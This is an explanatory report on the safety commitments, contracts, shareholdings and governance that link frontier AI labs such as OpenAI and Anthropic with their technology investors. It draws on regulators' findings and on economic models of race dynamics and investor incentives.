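# Safety partnerships between frontier AI labs and the technology companies that invest in them

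## The labs, their investors and what they promise each other

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both began as independent organisations, while Google DeepMind belongs to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on a few technology investors, which are far larger companies that own shares in them and also sell them computing power or chips. These are mainly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

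Labs and their technology investors mostly promise each other money and computing hardware, but they also make promises about safety. A joint safety commitment is a promise about the safe development or release of AI models that a lab and its investor make to each other, or together to the public. These commitments are part of a commercial relationship worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they are hard to judge without knowing how that relationship works.

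### Why the labs needed partners

To train a model, engineers run large amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjust billions of numerical settings until its predictions improve. This takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. After training, answering each customer's question takes more chip time. When Amazon announced a 2026 deal with Anthropic, it described a computing cluster, Project Rainier, with nearly half a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. The deal gives Anthropic up to five gigawatts of capacity, and one gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

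Labs have to pay for computing power and infrastructure before the revenue comes in. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on them in the first half of 2025. A year later the share had fallen to 55 percent, but half-year revenue had reached $16.3 billion, so the cost was roughly $9 billion. Labs also have to reserve capacity in advance, when they can only guess how many customers they will have.

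Venture capital funds could have supplied some of the cash but had no data centres to offer. The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, had both. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in September 2023, putting in $4 billion, and Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider. In 2024, Amazon announced that AWS had also become Anthropic's primary training partner, and that Anthropic had agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips and help Amazon improve them.

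Anthropic, at least, probably no longer needs its investors' cash, but it still depends on them for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand in late October 2026. In November Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion more, before fees, from its initial public offering. But Mowshowitz also put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and few companies can deliver capacity on that scale. The newest supply agreements Anthropic listed in May 2026 included up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom together. SpaceX was the only other supplier it named.

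### The usual deal

Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic is fairly typical. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones", while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. According to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, Amazon had used the same structure two months earlier, when it invested $50 billion in OpenAI alongside a cloud commitment of about $100 billion. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones.

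The milestones determine what a lab has to do to get the rest of its money. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus and found that Google's funding depends on revenue targets and Amazon's on units of computing capacity. The companies had blacked out the numbers. Much of the money has yet to be paid. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a July 2026 filing in which Amazon put the unpaid part of its pledge at $15 billion.

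Broadcom's arrangement goes furthest. It agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes, which Anthropic can use only to cover the rent on chips it leases from Broadcom and can never draw as cash.

Deals like these are partly circular, since Amazon funds Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money at Amazon, but Anthropic has committed to spend far more than Amazon has invested. By the time of the IPO, Amazon had put in about $18 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, while Anthropic owed Amazon at least $110 billion in spending by April 2036, whether or not it used the capacity. Even if Amazon pays out the remaining $15 billion, Anthropic will have to find more than two-thirds of that spending elsewhere, in the long run from customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions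 in compute*, pointed out that these customers can leave at any time, and that a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins.

Many of those customers also buy from Anthropic through its investors. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale and sees Anthropic's prices and terms on its platform.

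### Who holds what

Anthropic had to publish its large shareholdings when it went public, which OpenAI has not had to do. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The figure of about 27 percent for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from a Microsoft statement of 28 October 2025, reproduced by invest24. It predates Amazon's $50 billion, so Microsoft's share may well be smaller now. The figure for what Microsoft has actually paid comes from Game Industry Library's summary of a Microsoft quarterly filing. The figures for the smaller purchases at Anthropic's IPO come from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, and those for Microsoft's quarterly revenue from OpenAI come from Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

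| Lab | Investor | Stake | Money from investor to lab | Money from lab to investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% (Nov 2026), worth about $161bn | About $18bn | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% (Nov 2026), worth about $147bn | About $33bn, including $10bn at the IPO | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |
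| Anthropic | Nvidia | 0.91% bought at the IPO (Nov 2026) | $10bn | No minimum reported | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Total not published | Up to $5bn pledged (Nov 2025); $1bn of shares bought at the IPO (Nov 2026) | At least $47.2bn, to June 2033 | The Next Web; Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% (Oct 2025), worth about $135bn | $11.7bn paid of $13bn pledged (Dec 2025) | $10bn of revenue in the quarter to 30 Sept 2026 | invest24; Game Industry Library; Bishop |
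| OpenAI | Amazon | Percentage not published | $50bn (2026) | About $100bn pledged | The Next Web |

Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, but OpenAI has not published a list of shareholders showing the size of Nvidia's holding. Besides its shares in Anthropic, Amazon holds notes that convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. A cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents that for now. Microsoft's $1 billion purchase at the IPO added to an earlier holding, on which it had already booked a gain of $3.2 billion in the spring quarter (Microsoft, 2026).

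A technology investor earns from a lab when its shares in the lab rise in value and when the lab buys from it. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion on the morning of the IPO. Bishop found that OpenAI accounted for about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, more than Xbox did.

These investors' stakes in Anthropic mostly carry no voting rights. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and all of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N. If these investors influence safety decisions, they must do so mainly by other means, such as contract terms, payments and the supply of chips.

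Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Some investors also compete with the labs. Google has a large stake in Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses, Amazon has its Nova models, and Microsoft also trains its own. Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

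### What a joint safety commitment can look like

Joint safety commitments take three forms, and the practical differences lie in who can read them and who can insist on them.

One kind of promise is a term in a contract. The best-known example is the AGI clause, formerly part of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under it, Microsoft's rights would change once artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, was declared to exist. A contract term can be precise, and a court can enforce it. But normally only the companies that signed can sue over it, and they may prefer to renegotiate. Outsiders often cannot read the wording, or can read it only with the important numbers missing.

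Companies can also set up a joint review body, with members from both sides, to examine a model before its release. Microsoft and OpenAI created one called the Deployment Safety Board. Such a body can deal with situations that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract. How much it achieves depends on whether it has the power to stop a release and whether its members are willing to use it, and outsiders can't judge either without some record of its decisions.

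Labs and investors also share public pledges and industry standards, including the practices they develop through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Anyone can read these, but people can rarely sue over them. They also vary enormously in how much they commit anyone to. In its 2026 announcement, Amazon attributed its partnership with Anthropic to "a shared commitment to rapid innovation, responsible AI development, and delivering results for customers". It is hard to think of an event that would show this commitment had been broken. By contrast, if a lab pledged to publish the results of a particular test before each release, anyone could check whether it had done so.

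Many of the labs' safety promises refer to tests, policies and checks, whose names are easy to confuse. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a practice computer network and see whether it can break in. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It might require tighter security and restricted access before anyone outside the company can use a model that can break into well-defended networks. The lab is supposed to use the framework to decide how to act on evaluation results.

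An audit is a check by outsiders of whether a company's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. In the practice network example, an auditor would check whether the lab tested the version it later released, gave the model a fair chance to succeed, and applied the safeguards its own framework required. So a lab can do excellent evaluations and still fail an audit because it ignored the results. An auditor's findings are more credible when the auditor is independent, meaning that the lab and its investors do not control who the auditor is, what it is paid, what it may see or what it may publish.

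Independence matters because of conflicts of interest. Someone has a conflict of interest when they have promised to protect one thing, such as the safe release of a model, but stand to gain from something that could pull their judgement the other way, such as an earlier launch. The term does not imply misconduct. A cloud company whose staff sit on a joint safety board has a conflict of interest if a delay would cost it sales, even if those staff always vote to delay. So does a lab reviewing its own model, or an auditor who hopes the lab will hire it again next year. Anthropic's prospectus uses the term for a broader commercial problem. As Lichtenberg quotes it, the company's cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

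An investor's financial interests can also favor safety. An investor with $150 billion of a lab's shares would lose a great deal if one of the lab's models caused a disaster, so it might want more caution than the lab does. It is not obvious from the size of the stakes alone whether this incentive is stronger than the opposing one.

Three questions remain about joint safety commitments. What can they achieve, given investors' actual powers and the companies' joint work so far? How do money, contracts and competition between labs work against them? And how could an outsider with no access to the companies' private agreements find out whether the companies are keeping them?

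## What the agreements say on safety, control and money

If Anthropic stopped paying for its reserved computing capacity, Amazon could sue. It is much harder to find anyone who could sue over safety, because when labs and investors mention safety in connection with their deals, they mostly describe shared values, which are hard to enforce in court. An enforceable duty has to specify who must do what, and someone must have the right to insist on it.

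The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI was the only publicly known term in these deals that tied an investor's rights to how powerful a lab's AI had become. It lasted in various forms from 2019 to April 2026.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording through each later announcement.

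Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI excluded AGI from its licence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained details of the contracts for an inquiry. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that include AGI. OpenAI kept exclusive rights to the excepted technology. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its stated aim was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". If OpenAI built a system that could do most of the economy's work, the non-profit's board could decide what to do with it without having to license it to Microsoft.

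The charter's definition is too loose for a contract, since people could argue for years about whether a system met it. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI, and Microsoft would lose its rights, only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That came to about $100 billion. The test makes sense as a business arrangement, but it has little to do with the charter.

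The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

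Microsoft's own statement of 28 October 2025 announced a bigger change. The company's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies didn't publicly define those guardrails. In 2019 OpenAI had planned to withhold AGI from Microsoft.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On 27 April, they dropped both. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its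 removal.

The reported cause was a disagreement about cloud sales, and safety doesn't seem to have been a factor. OpenAI wanted to offer its products on AWS, and Microsoft was concerned that this could breach the Azure contract. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that chief executives Sam Altman and Satya Nadella personally negotiated the changes over a few weeks. As part of the settlement, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

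The original clause could have eased some of the commercial pressure on OpenAI at a dangerous moment. A lab that has promised its best technology to an exclusive partner may find it hard to hold a model back, because the partner has built products and sales forecasts around it. Since the licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could have delayed or withheld its most powerful system, and Microsoft would have had no contractual claim to it. OpenAI had this protection until October 2025, provided that its board wanted to use it.

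But nothing in the clause's known wording required either company to test a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. OpenAI could have declared that it had built AGI and started selling it the next day. The profit test was also a poor measure of danger. A lucrative and fairly harmless office assistant could have taken OpenAI past the threshold, while a model with little commercial value would have stayed within Microsoft's licence even if it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

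OpenAI also stood to gain financially by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing it for as long as possible. The expert panel might have reduced the influence of these incentives, depending on who chose the experts and what definition they had to apply.

The most basic weakness is that the parties to a contract can change it whenever they agree to, as Microsoft and OpenAI did twice in about six months. No outsider could require them to keep the clause, whereas OpenAI can't simply agree with Microsoft to drop the conditions that two state attorneys general attached to its restructuring.

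It is unclear whether the "safety guardrails" survived the second change. OpenAI wrote in April that Microsoft would "continue to have a license" to its models and products. This could mean the earlier conditions carried over, but they don't appear in that sentence.

### Amazon's promise about Bedrock

Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, which announced Amazon's first investment in September 2023, describes what looks like a real safety duty. Anthropic wrote that Amazon had committed, "as part of this agreement", to encouraging and applying "safety best practices" on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses rent AI models, including Claude.

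Anthropic had good reason to want this because Amazon's customers were going to be able to fine-tune Claude (train it further on their own data), which can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it to. Amazon was well placed to catch problems because the fine-tuning would happen on its service.

The words "as part of this agreement" suggest that the contract contains some version of the promise. If so, Anthropic could in principle sue Amazon for breaking it. But Anthropic would have to show which practices counted as best, and it would be suing its main supplier of computing power.

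Amazon's own announcement of the deal left out the promise about safety on Bedrock, which Anthropic had presented as a term of the deal. Amazon listed the chips, the cloud arrangements, customers' access to Claude and the investment of up to $4 billion. On safety, it listed the standards bodies and policy groups that the two companies belonged to, and noted that both had supported a set of voluntary commitments at the White House that July. It also included the usual notice to investors that expected benefits might not materialise. Readers would need to see the contract to tell which announcement is closer to its terms.

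In its other safety statements in 2023, Anthropic said that it would test new models before release, that Amazon would take only a minority stake, and that Anthropic's governance would stay as it was, under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These statements gave Amazon no part in safety decisions, so any protection they offered came from keeping the investor out. But Amazon noted that AWS would run Anthropic's most important workloads, "including safety research", so Anthropic depends on Amazon's computers for its safety research too.

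The 2023 promise named a product and a party responsible for it. The later announcements are less specific, at least where they describe what the companies have in common. The main news in 2024 was about chips, and in 2026 Amazon wrote of a "shared commitment" to responsible AI development. The 2023 promise may still bind Amazon, since leaving a contract term out of a new press release doesn't cancel it.

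### The other deals

It isn't clear whether the remaining deals have any safety terms. Those deals are Google's with Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia's joint deal with Anthropic, and Amazon's and Nvidia's separate deals with OpenAI. The financial press has mostly covered shares, chips and cloud spending. Nolan reported, for example, that Google's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 15 percent. The cap limits Google's control but places no safety requirements on either company.

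This is weak evidence about what the contracts contain, because financial reporters have little reason to mention a paragraph about model testing and the companies have published few of the agreements. Anthropic is a partial exception, since anyone can now search the contracts it filed with its prospectus for safety terms. OpenAI has not yet had to file comparable documents publicly.

The money terms are much clearer, and far more detailed than any published safety promise between a lab and an investor. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google still owed Anthropic up to $20 billion in promised funding, subject to conditions, and that buying $10 billion of shares at the IPO reduced this to up to $10 billion. The chipmaker AMD made a similar purchase of $2.5 billion, which counted against an earlier pledge "on a dollar-for-dollar basis".

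### What regulators found when they could demand documents

Two competition regulators have seen much more of the agreements than the public has. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on public reporting and on information the companies provided until September 2024. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

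The staff found that the investors had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". Some might be able to influence the lab through board seats or consultation rights. A consultation right generally requires a lab to ask for the investor's view before taking certain decisions, but leaves it free to disagree. Some agreements also gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. The partnerships also left open the possibility of the investors buying the labs outright.

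The labs had to spend a large portion of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. The staff suggested that investors might use this requirement to reduce their potential losses. It also makes changing clouds harder, because a lab may have to get out of a contract and then rework software written for one company's chips. This gives the investor some power over the lab even without votes.

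Exclusivity has loosened since the study. The Microsoft–OpenAI terms of April 2026 let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. In a 2026 announcement on the website of GIC, one of its investors, Anthropic describes Claude as available on the three largest cloud platforms.

Perhaps the most important finding for safety was that investors could get access to sensitive information about the labs' models, development methods, finances and customers. Some agreements let the companies place engineers inside each other's organisations. The staff worried that investors could use what they learned to build competing products.

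The same access could help with safety. An investor with engineers inside a lab might notice a problem months before any outsider, but it might also keep quiet about the problem. The lab, in turn, has some reason to withhold its most worrying results from a company that sells rival models. The FTC staff were studying competition and didn't investigate any of this.

Their study also leaves out most of the detail an outsider would want. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised what the companies had told them, and warned that some terms applied to only some of the partnerships. So a reader often can't tell which investor had which right. The staff also said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners supported the study only in part.

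The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI is more revealing, since it names both companies throughout. The regulator had to work out whether Microsoft's position amounted to a merger under UK law, which recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence:** the investor can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control:** the investor can determine the company's policy, even without a majority of the votes.
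- **A controlling interest:** the investor has full legal control.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. The CMA can review a deal if an investor reaches one of these levels or moves up from one to the next, provided the companies are large enough in the UK. It normally has four months to do so after the deal is complete and public.

To decide which level applies, the CMA looks at what happens in practice as well as at votes and board seats. With AI labs, it considers whether agreements on computing power or distribution have made the lab so dependent on a partner that the partner can influence or control the lab's commercial policy.

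The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. It suspected that Microsoft had helped bring him back and might have gained control of the company. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and now had "a high level" of it, but did not control the company. The 2019 deal was too old to review, so the CMA had no jurisdiction.

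Microsoft's formal rights were modest for a company that had invested more than $13 billion. Its voting rights were limited to the usual protections for a financial investor. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements it could appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed the right. It gained a non-voting observer's seat in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

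Microsoft's influence came mostly from its other roles. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and held the exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA put particular weight on a change in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up much of its exclusivity over new capacity in return for the right to be offered that business first. This made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. Without the change, the CMA might have found it harder to rule out control.

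OpenAI changed its account of the relationship during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. That submission may be the best existing evidence of how an investor puts pressure on a lab, but the published decision omits the description, the names of the inputs and the examples for commercial confidentiality.

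The CMA had already closed two inquiries into Anthropic's investors. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small. Because that decision was based on size, it provides little evidence of how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions are now dated. Public reports put Google's total investment at $2.55 billion when the FTC staff published their study, and in November 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the IPO alone.

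Neither regulator asked whether an investor had affected a safety decision. The CMA's finding is still relevant because choosing when to release a model is both a commercial and a safety decision. If Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, it probably had some influence over release dates. The CMA's decision doesn't establish whether Microsoft used that influence to speed releases up or slow them down.

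### Votes at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have very few formal rights as shareholders in Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five share classes in the company's October 2026 IPO filing (S-1). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9 percent, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

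Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which let them vote only where the law requires it. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares. Amazon's preferred stock was already non-voting before the IPO, as AllMind notes. Zinner found that all seven companies in the private share sale alongside the IPO, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares.

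The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Anthropic created the trust to keep financial interests from dominating its most consequential decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

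The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then up to three as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Taking money from investors could therefore increase the Trust's power, which is the reverse of what usually happens when a start-up raises money.

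However, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions, but this does not give the trustees a veto. To stop a model's release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

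The Trust has the right to a board majority but doesn't always have one. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's seats now needs additional approval.

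The trustees choose their own successors. Lichtenberg lists the current four as a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may well be good at spotting conflicts of interest, but they would probably need help to judge the quality of a dangerous-capability test.

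The Trust can be overruled. In the pre-IPO charter, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders do this, and supposed that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. If so, the main threat to the Trust's independence comes from inside Anthropic rather than from Amazon or Google.

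The investors' remaining power comes from their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised funding, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, comes due in the twelve months after September 2026. The directors have to meet those bills whoever elected them, and delaying a profitable model for a long time would make that harder. Zinner cautions that suppliers having these rights doesn't show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic.

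## When an investor gains from a lab's caution: the economic and legal arguments

An investor might use its influence to slow a lab down or to hurry it along, depending on how much it would lose from an accident or a delay. Either could cost it billions of dollars.

### Reasons for caution and reasons for speed

When a lab's model fails, the lab's investor can also lose reputation and customers. Suppose a bank uses Claude through AWS and the model deletes the bank's records. The bank would probably complain to Amazon as well as to Anthropic, and it could move its storage and databases to another cloud along with its AI.

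The investor also has more to lose in court. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that companies may give catastrophes too little weight if their losses can't exceed what they are able to pay. A small lab that caused $500 billion of damage would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone, but an investor worth trillions might have to pay the full amount.

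Courts don't normally make shareholders pay a company's debts, so an investor that only held shares would lose no more than their value. It would usually be liable for damages only if it had done something itself, such as selling the model or building it into a product. Much of an investor's legal exposure therefore comes from its cloud and software business, which is also its main reason to want new models quickly.

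Investors may also be better judges of safety than most customers. Askell and colleagues argue that markets reward safe products only when buyers can tell which products are safe, and that few buyers of AI can. A cloud company with its own AI researchers, and sometimes engineers inside the lab, has a better chance of telling which are safe.

An investor can also lose from a lab's caution. A new model brings in customers, whose use increases the investor's cloud sales, and the investor may have promised its own customers that a product built on the model will be ready by a certain date. Investors with their own models have mixed incentives. Google might gain customers for Gemini if Anthropic delayed a version of Claude, so Anthropic has a reason to distrust any advice from Google to wait. Google would also find it awkward to demand a strict standard from Anthropic without applying it to Gemini.

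### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and serve only to show how these incentives combine.

A lab is considering whether to delay a model for more safety work. The delay would cost the lab $4 billion and its investor, which owns 15 percent of the lab, $1 billion in profit on cloud sales. The extra work would cut the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. The accident would cost society $500 billion, including $20 billion for the lab and $30 billion for the investor directly, through lawsuits and lost customers.

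The delay costs the investor $1.6 billion, which is 15 percent of the lab's $4 billion cost plus $1 billion of its own. An accident would cost the investor $33 billion, which is 15 percent of the lab's $20 billion loss plus $30 billion of its own. The delay lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, which is worth $0.66 billion to the investor. The investor therefore opposes the delay because it would lose more than it gains, although the reduction in risk is worth $10 billion to society.

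| Whose position | Cost of the delay | Benefit of the delay | In favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $4bn | $0.4bn | No |
| The investor | $1.6bn | $0.66bn | No |
| The investor, if it lost no cloud sales | $0.6bn | $0.66bn | Just |
| The investor, if it only held shares | $0.6bn | $0.06bn | No |

An investor that only held shares would view the delay as the lab does, because its stake reduces the lab's costs and benefits in the same proportion. In this example, the investor's direct exposure makes it less opposed to the delay than the lab is. It gets back about 41 cents for each dollar the delay costs it, compared with 10 cents for the lab.

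The third row may be closer to some real contracts than the second. Anthropic has to pay Amazon even for capacity it doesn't use, so a short delay might cost Amazon little in cloud revenue. A long delay could still hurt Amazon if it left Anthropic unable to pay.

In general, the investor favours a delay when

p × (s × A + D) > s × C + M − r × G

Here p is the reduction in the chance of an accident, s is the investor's share of the lab, A is the lab's loss in an accident, and D is the investor's direct loss. C is the delay's cost to the lab, and M is the cloud profit the investor forgoes. The last term applies when the investor also owns a share r of a rival lab that gains G from the delay.

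With the other figures unchanged, the investor favors the delay once D passes $77 billion. If it also owns 10 percent of a rival that gains $3 billion from the delay, the threshold falls to $62 billion. Companies have faced bills of that size. BP put the cost of its 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at about $65 billion.

The result also depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure well. The investor would support the delay if it believed the extra work cut the risk by five points instead of two. People with a stake in the launch could easily persuade themselves that the smaller number was right.

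The example assumes everyone cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for much of their analysis but call it a kind of worst case, because companies consist of people who mostly don't want to hurt anyone.

### What competition does to safety

Much of the cost of a delay comes from competitors, who can win customers while the lab waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem.

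In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

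Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows how capable anyone is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety.

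If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. With five teams, it is 90 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers their chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with those settings, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 83 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later study, qualifies this result. Teams may race harder if they learn they are close, but may compete less if they learn they are far apart. This matters for safety partnerships because test results reveal how capable a model is. An investor with inside knowledge of two labs could also, even by accident, reveal to each how close the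 other is.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, but labs release new models several times a year. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race without an end and that companies that arrive second sometimes do better than the first, both of which would weaken the case for rushing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first lab to finish has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the risk it creates.

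With three labs, Gan's baseline race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending, set to maximise the labs' combined value, lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab slows to the spending level in that rule, its rivals also slow a little and the risk falls to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A promise to slow down between one lab and its investor therefore can't reduce the risk much further than this, even if they keep it.

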